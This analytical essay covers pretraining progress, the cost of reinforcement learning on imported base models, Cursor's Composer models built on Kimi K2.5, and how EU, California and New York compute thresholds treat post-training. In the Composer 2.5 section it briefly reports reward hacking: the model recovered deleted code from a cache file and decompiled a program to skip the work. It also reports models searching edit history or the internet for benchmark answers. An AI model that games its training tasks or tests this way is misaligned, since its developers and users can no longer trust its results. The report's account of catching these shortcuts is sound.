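|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

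Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The line then falls steeply, with a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and another for a later internal model. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automated research.

Microsoft's figure is the only one from another developer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said his team had measured MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text with OpenAI's permission. He considered the scores directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. He put the model "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that he had made a stronger claim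 to employees a month earlier, saying that Microsoft's base was better than Sol's and had taken a quarter of the compute. Nobody outside the two companies has checked either claim.

### What could distort the series

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. Pachocki chose this code because his teams rely on it most, but he concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their abilities. The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. Adding more code to pretraining will improve a model's score on this test more than its performance in history or medicine. There is also little held-out text, so small differences in score are unreliable.

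Changing the tokenizer also distorts the score, which is an average per token. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a body of code into 250,000 tokens and a new one splits it into 240,000. Two models that predict the code equally well have the same total error, but with the new tokenizer that error is averaged over fewer tokens. A score of 0.91 with the old tokenizer becomes 0.95 with the new one. That artificial rise is nearly half as large as the real fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

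OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If it doesn't, and the new tokens are longer on this text, OpenAI's base models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the flat stretch of the chart suggests. Toby Ord suspects more generally that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

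The tokenizer couldn't explain the fall after GPT-5.2 unless OpenAI changed it again. Suleyman suggests reporting the error per byte of text, which would remove the effect of token length but not the effect of training on different kinds of data.

### Two explanations for the same progress

Models improved rapidly during the flat stretch. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, on which OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025. Scores rose nearly 14 points in those 13 months, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If OpenAI's base models hardly changed in that time, most of the difference came from post-training and longer reasoning.

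Epoch AI had earlier estimated how much pretraining the new method was worth by fitting a curve relating pretraining compute to scores. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. For the move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about ten times, although individual results ranged from no gain to a hundredfold. Yet the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models before them.

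The estimate is rough, and it assumes that each reasoning model came from the older model in its pair, which outsiders can't confirm. For the Claude pair, only about half of the gain (measured in factors of ten) came from the training, and the rest from letting the model reason for longer. The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and models with reasoning training did little better at creative writing or at identifying where photographs were taken. Even so, a method that delivers several times the effect of the compute it uses is very useful to someone who can't pretrain.

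OpenAI's account of 2026 emphasizes the base models. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with the company's recent advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. His colleagues had been giving their models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and they began to get important results once they switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) adds that models with better pretraining had become much more capable even without written-out reasoning, which is hard to explain if all the progress came from teaching them to reason for longer.

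The timing doesn't prove that the better base caused the mathematical results. As Mowshowitz points out, everything tends to improve at once, so new abilities will appear as loss falls, whether or not the lower loss causes them. OpenAI had presumably also improved its post-training by the time it switched models. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to apply the new post-training to an old base, or the old post-training to the new one, and publish the results.

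### Creating capability and eliciting it

Pachocki's theory that pretraining creates capabilities and later training elicits them applies to both periods. He describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" something that pretrained models could already do. He accepts that the line between the phases can blur, but thinks the distinction holds.

On this theory, GPT-4's base model already contained much of what OpenAI's models could do in 2025, and the company took more than two years to bring it out. That might be true. The small amount of compute used for early reasoning training supports it, since 147,000 GPU-hours of post-training would be surprisingly little for creating R1's abilities from nothing. The chess results also support it, because a better base led to a better model after the same RL.

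"Latent" can mean several things. If it means that the base model would solve the problem given enough attempts, then pass@k can test the claim, but OpenAI hasn't published such results for GPT-4's base. If it means that some amount of training could bring the ability out, then every gain on an unchanged base counts as elicitation by definition, and no result could disprove the theory. The solution to the three-step problem above, for example, was latent in the second sense but would have taken thousands of attempts to find.

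GPT-4.5 is the hardest model to explain if a model's ability comes mostly from pretraining. Mowshowitz thinks its base is about as good as that of the much later GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used more pretraining compute for it than for GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI notes that o1 and two versions of the small o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers where one might expect a larger pretrained model to do well. Between 2023 and 2025, better post-training on an ordinary base could produce a better model than ordinary post-training on a better base.

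That doesn't show that bases matter little. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's bases barely changed in those years, so they can't explain much of the change in anything else. In the chess experiments, the bases varied widely and had a large, persistent effect. The record since GPT-5.2 looks more like those experiments, because the bases are changing again.

Pachocki's distinction usefully describes how OpenAI builds models, but the evidence from 2023 to 2025 doesn't support using it to rank pretraining above post-training. The more practical finding for an importer is that OpenAI was apparently still getting large gains from bases of roughly GPT-4's quality almost three years after GPT-4. A haven that obtained an older base could expect to improve it too, particularly if the original developer had done little RL.

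### What a base one generation behind would cost

An importer competing with the frontier can't count on reasoning training to close a gap, because its rivals apply the same training to better base models. It has to do more RL than they do. Under the log-linear law, if its model trails by G points after equal RL, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds B points, the importer needs 10^(G/B) times as much RL compute as its rivals to match them.

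B appears to be about 15 points on AIME in the middle of the score range, based on OpenAI's charts. The table starts from the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The table is an illustration, since Xiaomi trained on quite different tasks.

| Shortfall after equal RL | RL compute needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.2 times | $5.6 million |
| 15 points | 10 times | $26 million |
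| 30 points | 100 times | $260 million |
| 45 points | 1,000 times | $2.6 billion |

A shortfall of a few points is cheap to make up with RL. For a shortfall of somewhere between 21 and 27 points, RL would cost as much as a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is $70 million to $160 million at the two prices used earlier. Beyond that, a developer free to choose would do better to pretrain a stronger base.

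The true cost is probably higher than the table's estimate. In the chess experiments, weaker bases also gained less from each tenfold increase in RL. If the importer's model gained 12 points instead of 15, closing a 30-point shortfall would take about 316 times as much RL and cost roughly $820 million. The importer would also need far more tasks than its rivals. If the weaker base has a lower ceiling, as the 8-billion-parameter model had compared with Llama 4 Scout, no amount of RL on the same tasks would close the gap.

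The least certain part is how many points a generation amounts to. The comparison with Scout is one of the few direct measurements, but Scout and the smaller model weren't successive generations of the same series. Ord's millionfold estimate for a full GPT generation implies that far more compute is needed, but it is much less reliable. For today's frontier, the relevant step might be from a base model near 0.82 to one near 0.76. Nobody has published the result of giving both base models the same RL, and Pachocki says that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

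An importer would want to avoid making the better base because it is expensive. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft pretrained its model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. That is about 14.6 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as many as Khatri and colleagues used for their longest RL run on the same type of chip. But the compute needed to reach a given quality can fall quickly. If Suleyman is right that Microsoft needed a quarter of OpenAI's compute to reach a similar level, a haven one generation behind might spend less by waiting for someone to release a better base than by making up the difference with RL.

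Premise 2 of the haven argument is therefore strongest for parity in a single field with checkable answers, where starting from a base slightly behind the best would require perhaps two to ten times as much RL compute. It is weak for general parity, because gains from RL carry over so little to other fields that the importer's model would stay about as far behind as its base in most of them. A fixed danger level is easier to reach than either kind of parity. Once a good enough base can be imported, the haven needs only enough RL compute to take that base past the danger level.

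## Products built by post-training another developer's base

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor has described Composer 2's training in detail, so the model is a good practical test of premise 2, that post-training can bring an imported base model to the frontier.

Cursor didn't mention Kimi at the launch. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that users found out, and that co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss". In a statement that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

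### Choosing a base

The Cursor research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight candidates for the base model: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The team tested whether each model knew facts about software libraries that earlier Composer models had needed to look up, whether it could reconstruct a file after dozens of edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code.

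| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding knowledge (higher is better) | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Error in reconstructing files (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
| Total prediction error on Cursor's code, in millions (lower is better) | 13.81 | 11.75 | 14.11 |

The prediction test resembles OpenAI's log-perplexity series, but Cursor added up the error over the whole codebase instead of averaging it per token. Differences between tokenizers therefore don't distort the comparison.

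The team ignored scores on agent benchmarks because RL can change those abilities drastically. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 even though GLM-5 beat it on all three of the agent benchmarks that Cursor later reported. It also passed over DeepSeek-V3.2, which had 15 percent less prediction error than Kimi and won the file test. Cursor cited Kimi's strong overall results and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. Nobody has published the result of giving all three bases the same training, so it isn't clear whether Cursor chose the best one.

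### Continued pretraining and the Qwen3-Coder test

Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a data mix dominated by code. Most of this training used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used passages of up to 256,000 tokens, followed by a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Cursor counts the fine-tuning as part of continued pretraining.

Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, described the amount of continued pretraining as "almost sort of pre-training scale" in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said the model learned about libraries, common code patterns and the world in general at this stage, but learned to write correct code consistently only during RL.

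To check that this stage was worthwhile, the team ran a smaller experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They continued the model's pretraining with three amounts of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then gave each version the same light fine-tuning and RL run. Versions with lower prediction error before RL earned higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

This result agrees with what Shen and colleagues found in chess, and the setting is much closer to a commercial product. But three versions of one model are a small sample. The experiment also doesn't show whether the versions would eventually have reached different ceilings, or whether Cursor would have gained more by using the compute for RL. It does suggest that an importer with enough suitable data can improve its base before RL begins.

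### Reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions

Cursor ran RL in environments that imitated real sessions in its editor, with the tools the finished model would use. The model attempted each task several times, and Cursor rewarded each attempt according to the quality of its code. Cursor never reused a task, which avoided the overfitting that Tan and colleagues saw after many repetitions but required a large supply of tasks. Later in training, it chose harder tasks more often.

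Some tasks were too long for the model's context window, so the model learned to write summaries of its progress and continue from them. The reward for the final result applied to every token the model wrote during the attempt, including the summaries, so a summary that left out something important was likely to lower that reward.

Cursor also subtracted a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

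Here x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor didn't publish its values for k and q. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, going from one unit of effort to two adds 0.64 to the penalty, while going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.10. The penalty therefore gives the model a strong incentive to finish easy jobs quickly and a much weaker one to cut hard jobs short.

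Both the average score and the best score in several attempts rose during RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. The scores don't establish this, because the best of a few attempts also improves if RL only makes rare successes more common, as in the ten-problem example in the previous section. Cursor would need to compare the models over hundreds of attempts to tell the two explanations apart.

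### Composer 2 against its base and its rivals

Cursor tested Composer 2 on three benchmarks. CursorBench is Cursor's private collection of tasks from its engineers' work. SWE-bench Multilingual consists mostly of isolated bug fixes in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line tasks. Where a model's developer reported a different score, the table gives that score in brackets.

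| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Cursor's gain over Kimi K2.5 varies widely by test. It is 25.3 points on CursorBench and between 10.9 and 14.4 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it is 8.6 points when Cursor runs both models, but only 0.7 against Moonshot's own score for Kimi. Moonshot used a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and this raised Kimi's score by 7.9 points, almost as much as all of Cursor's training did.

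These gains are also measured against Moonshot's finished model, which had already been post-trained. They don't separate the effect of Cursor's continued pretraining from that of its RL.

CursorBench has some advantages over the public tests. Its tasks are larger, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and its instructions are shorter and vaguer, like those of real users. Because the tasks are private, other developers can't easily train on them. But Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness and on similar work, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model fits Cursor's product. Cursor's customers pay for that fit, but it makes Composer 2 look closer to its rivals in general programming than it is. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 led Composer 2 by 4.8 points in Cursor's harness and by 13.4 points on OpenAI's figure.

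Composer 2 supports only a narrow claim of parity, because it had nearly caught up with the best models at software engineering inside Cursor but not at programming in general.

### Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model started from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as its predecessor and was trained with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. For one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result.

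The model sometimes found ways to avoid doing the work. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor caught these cases with automated monitoring. An importer that generates tasks on this scale also needs to be able to find such loopholes.

Cursor also added a training signal for individual mistakes. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist during a session of several hundred calls, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, so an importer can use it without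 access to a stronger model.

The scores below come from Cursor's *介绍 Composer 2.5*, the Chinese edition of its product page. They include results on a newer version of CursorBench with harder tasks. The Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scores on the two public tests are the ones their developers reported.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
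| Composer 2 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.6 (default), 64.8 (maximum effort) | 80.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2 (default), 64.3 (very high effort) | 77.8 | 82.7 |

Composer 2.5 was about level with Opus 4.7 on all three tests, and with GPT-5.5 on two. Some independent support comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which ranked Composer 2.5 third on its Coding Agent Index and first on a set of especially hard software tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. These results are much better evidence for parity in one field than Composer 2's were, although GPT-5.5 had a large lead of 13.4 points on Terminal-Bench.

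Scores on the public tests call for some caution, whichever company reports them. In a July 2026 talk, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that models, including Cursor's own, had learned to look for solutions in a project's edit history or online. Robinson (2026) noted in *Recursive Model Improvement* that hiding the history and restricting internet access changed the scores noticeably.

The earlier versions of Composer give a rough idea of how much coding benchmark scores rise with more RL. Cursor says Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much RL as Composer 1. Its score was 6.2 points higher on CursorBench, 9.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. If the extra RL caused the whole gain, each tenfold increase in RL added about 5 to 7 points, less than half the rate on OpenAI's AIME charts. At that rate, closing the gap with GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench would take more than 80 times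 as much RL.

Composer 2.5 shows why such an extrapolation can be too pessimistic. It scored 7.6 points higher than Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench, almost as large a gain as in the earlier step, though Cursor's figures suggest that the company less than doubled its own training compute. Better tasks and methods probably account for much of the gain, as one would expect from Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

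### Whose compute was it?

Robinson responded to the criticism of Composer 2 by saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. The Indian Express quotes him as adding that "the rest is from our training". For Composer 2.5, a caption on Cursor's product page states that 85 percent of the compute went into "additional training and RL". Both figures come from Cursor, and in both cases Cursor's share includes continued pretraining as well as RL. Build Fast with AI (2026), a company blog, describes the 85 percent as Cursor's post-training, but it also counts continued pretraining as post-training.

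If the two statements count the base in the same way, they imply that Cursor's own compute grew from 3 to 5.7 times the base's total, an increase of about 90 percent.

Converting the shares to FLOP requires an estimate for the base. Moonshot has reported pretraining Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then using about 15 trillion more, including images, to turn it into K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives:

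6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the base accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, the total was 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Cursor's part was 1.8 × 10²⁵. The table gives a range for each figure. The low end assumes that Cursor counted only Kimi K2's original 15.5 trillion tokens as the base. The ranges also treat "about a quarter" as 20 to 30 percent and allow for rounding in the 85 percent.

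| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lineage (10²⁵ FLOP) | 2.3 (1.0 to 2.9) | 3.9 (1.9 to 4.0) |
| Cursor's own training (10²⁵ FLOP) | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.3) | 3.3 (1.6 to 3.5) |

At the two prices used in earlier sections, Cursor's training cost $12 million to $28 million for Composer 2 and $23 million to $53 million for Composer 2.5, by the central estimates. The estimated amount of training for Composer 2 is feasible with the "tens of thousands of GPUs" that Cassano says Cursor has. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed would need about a month, and Cursor used newer and faster chips.

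The ranges don't cover the possibility that Cursor measured its shares in GPU-hours or dollars. If it did, its FLOP would be lower, because RL uses more machine time per operation than pretraining does. The reduction could perhaps be as much as two-thirds if RL dominated and generation was very inefficient. Cassano claims that Cursor's generation is efficient. He argues that well-tuned RL needs only about a third as many GPUs for generation as for training, which is the ratio of the operations involved. Cursor also does much of its arithmetic at low precision, which fits more operations into each GPU-hour and would make its FLOP higher.

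RL's share of Composer 2's training compute is uncertain, but Cursor's statement narrows the range. If Cursor's training used three times as much compute as the base, RL must have used more than the base unless continued pretraining used over twice as much. Cassano's description of continued pretraining as "almost" pretraining scale suggests that it didn't. If Cursor's account is right, Composer 2, like Grok 4, probably used at least as much compute for RL as for pretraining. That strengthens premise 1, but only as far as one can trust Cursor's figure, which came without a unit in a brief public reply to criticism.

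### K2 Think and INTELLECT-3

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 built K2 Think, one of two much smaller projects from 2025. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on examples of long reasoning and then trained it by RL on problems with checkable answers. This is close to the haven scenario in form, since a well-funded group outside the United States and China post-trained an imported base. However, developers in the United Arab Emirates also pretrain their own models.

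The K2 Think team claimed that its model matched much larger open models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich, who run the independent mathematics leaderboard MathArena, rejected the comparison. They found that the training data included some of the test problems. For the published scores, K2 Think also generated three answers and another model picked the best, while the rival models got only one attempt. In the Zurich group's own tests, K2 Think was clearly behind the larger models. It was a capable mathematics model for its size, but it didn't match frontier models even in that field.

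Prime Intellect, an American start-up, built INTELLECT-3 on the base model of Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The company used 512 H200 chips for about two months of fine-tuning and RL, or at most about 740,000 GPU-hours. That is five times DeepSeek's total for R1, though on a different chip. In Prime Intellect's own tests, INTELLECT-3 outperformed Zhipu's finished version of the same base in mathematics and coding.

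INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 both suggest that an outside developer can improve on the original developer's post-training. But INTELLECT-3 isn't evidence for either kind of parity, because a model can beat another built on a mid-sized base and still fall short of the frontier. Composer 2.5 came much closer, with a larger base, far more compute and a commercial product that let its developer learn what users needed.

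### Specialised and general parity

Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor only needs its model to do software engineering inside its own product, so it tries to fill the whole drive with what that task requires. A specialised model can then be smaller and cheaper than a general one of equal skill at the task. His interviewer objected that larger general models had overtaken small coding specialists in the past. Cassano replied that the leading laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models' programming skill doesn't come from generality alone.

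If Cassano is right, the choice that helps Composer in programming should hurt it elsewhere, because the training may overwrite knowledge that Cursor's users rarely need. The published results cover only software work, so they don't show how much Composer lost and provide no evidence of general parity. They also don't show whether Composer passes any fixed danger level. Skill with large codebases should help it find and exploit software flaws, but Cursor hasn't published a test of that ability.

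Cursor turned to pretraining when it wanted a general model. Robinson said it did so because it wanted a much larger and smarter model, control over every aspect of training, and new data that would make the model good at more than coding. Cassano said Cursor hadn't done this earlier because starting with RL and working backwards let it get a useful model to customers long before it could have learned to pretrain one.

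Cursor also described itself as "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced a partnership with SpaceX, whose AI division owns the Colossus cluster. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that the two companies were training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times as much compute as Cursor used for its previous models (*Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 put the model at 1.5 trillion parameters and the cluster at more than 100,000 GPUs (*刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”*, 2026).

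This was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a jointly trained model, Cursor's first built for more than software engineering, but doesn't say that the companies trained it from scratch. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, along with research papers and material from other professions. It also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's private test.

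If the multiple of 10 to 20 refers to the whole lineage of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 took between 2 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026).

The move doesn't prove that Kimi had reached its limit. Composer 2.5 was still improving quickly on the same base, and Cursor changed its approach just as it gained access to one of the world's largest clusters. But Cursor's reasons fit the view that post-training can bring an imported base to parity more easily in one field than in general. Cursor also kept Composer 2.5 on sale, at a quarter of Grok 4.5's price for input tokens and less than half its price for output tokens, and promised new models of the same size.

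## How laws and proposed limits treat post-training

If Cursor's figures are right, it did most of the training behind Composer 2.5, although it started from a Moonshot model. Legislators who set compute thresholds mostly pictured one company doing one large run, so it is not immediately clear who is legally responsible for a model with two developers. Premise 3 of the haven argument is that rules on pretraining don't apply to post-training. Under European law, this is false for a very large post-training run and mostly true for a small one, though in both cases much depends on where the developer sells the model.

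### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

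Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when the cumulative compute used to train a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Under Recital 111, the total includes activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital doesn't name RL, but its list only gives examples, and RL clearly fits the description. The EU's count is therefore broader than the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler recommended.

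Training that continues after release, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle of real-time RL, fits the recital less well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this problem. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does to its model after the large pretraining run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company therefore can't reset its compute total by calling the next version a new model.

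An annex to the guidelines offers two ways to estimate training compute, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The two estimates could differ widely for RL. The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and by the fraction of that speed they reach. Using Olmo 3's pretraining fraction for its RL stage as well would put RL at about 9 percent of pretraining compute, compared with half a percent under the architecture-based formula.

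Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, without new legislation. The Digital Omnibus, the main revision of the Act in 2026, applies from 27 July. Mayer Brown (2026) describes its purpose as simplifying implementation and reducing overlap with other EU rules.

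### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test in the European Commission's *General FAQ* is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects this only in exceptional circumstances.

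This test never applies to the original developer, because its later training always counts as part of the same model. The same RL run can therefore have different legal results depending on who does it. If Moonshot had trained Composer 2 itself, it would have remained the provider of one model with a higher training compute total. Because Cursor did the training, there may be two models and two providers. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that both companies may then have to comply.

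Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* sets out a fallback for modifiers who neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The fallback is sometimes much stricter than the main rule. A third of Kimi K2.5's estimated compute is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly sixty times the lower fallback threshold. Nvidia's RL run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, at roughly 10²³ FLOP, would be about three times the lower fallback threshold. In practice, modifiers can usually estimate the compute from the number of parameters and tokens, so the main rule should apply to most well-known open-weight models.

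The main rule leaves a lot of room for post-training on a large base model. Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, which puts the one-third threshold at 1.3 × 10²⁵. Nvidia could have made its RL run more than a hundred times larger and stayed below that. The threshold is also set in operations, and RL uses fewer operations than its chip-hours suggest. The highest estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL is 28 percent of its pretraining FLOP, so an outside company could have done the same RL on Xiaomi's base model without exceeding the threshold.

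A series of modifiers might also stay below the one-third threshold. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they receive, the final model will have taken about 2.2 times the compute of the original, though no company will have passed the threshold. The Commission might not accept this, because the compute test is only an indication. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission will assess case by case whether a change is significant.

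The argument for the one-third rule is that thousands of companies fine-tune open models, and very few of them change a model's risks. Making each one document the whole model would burden small firms with questions that only the original developer can answer. The Commission requires companies that do cross the threshold to document only their own modification. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

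### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. A developer can therefore cross the threshold by adding RL to a model that was below it.

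The law is less clear when the preceding model came from someone else. It defines a frontier model by the compute that went into it, which suggests adding up the whole lineage. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold in training that model. The natural reading is that an importer has to use 10²⁶ operations itself. If neither the original company nor the importer used enough compute on its own, there could be a frontier model without a frontier developer.

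Under SB 53, only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A big RL update can therefore trigger a new report even when the base model is unchanged.

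New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test. The version the legislature passed that June was wider in that it also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. That clause addressed a way for a company to obtain much of another model's ability with little training compute of its own.

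### A haven developer that spends three times the base's compute

A company in a haven could download an open-weight base and spend three times the base's training compute on post-training, the ratio that Robinson's statement implies for Composer 2. That is nine times the EU's one-third threshold, so the company would be the provider of a new model if it offered the result in the EU. Any further duties would depend on the size of the base.

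| Base compute (FLOP) | The company's own compute | Whole lineage | EU, if the company offers the model there | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | Provider; no presumption of systemic risk | Below the threshold |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ (like Kimi K2.5) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Provider; presumed systemic risk | Below the threshold |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Provider; presumed systemic risk | Frontier model, but the company is probably not a frontier developer |
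| 4 × 10²⁵ (like Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Provider; presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |

As the second row shows, a company that did what Cursor apparently did would have the EU's full set of duties and none of California's. The EU duties would apply whether or not the base model's compute is counted, because the company's own 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP already exceeds the threshold.

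The base model's developer does not become responsible for the new model in any of these cases, but it keeps any duties it has for its own model. In the second row, those are the ordinary EU duties, which apply only if it offers the base model in Europe. Open-source developers are exempt from some of them.

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where they are established or where they trained the model. Placing a model on the market can mean selling access through an API or offering the weights for download. Providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. The duties in California's SB 53 don't depend on where the model was trained either, though the state would need jurisdiction over the company to enforce them.

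If the company keeps the model for its own use, or sells it only in the haven and other permissive countries, the EU's rules don't apply. A European firm that built such a model into a product might itself count as the provider, because the guidelines treat the downstream firm that way when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU. So a company can use a haven to escape European rules only if it doesn't want European customers.

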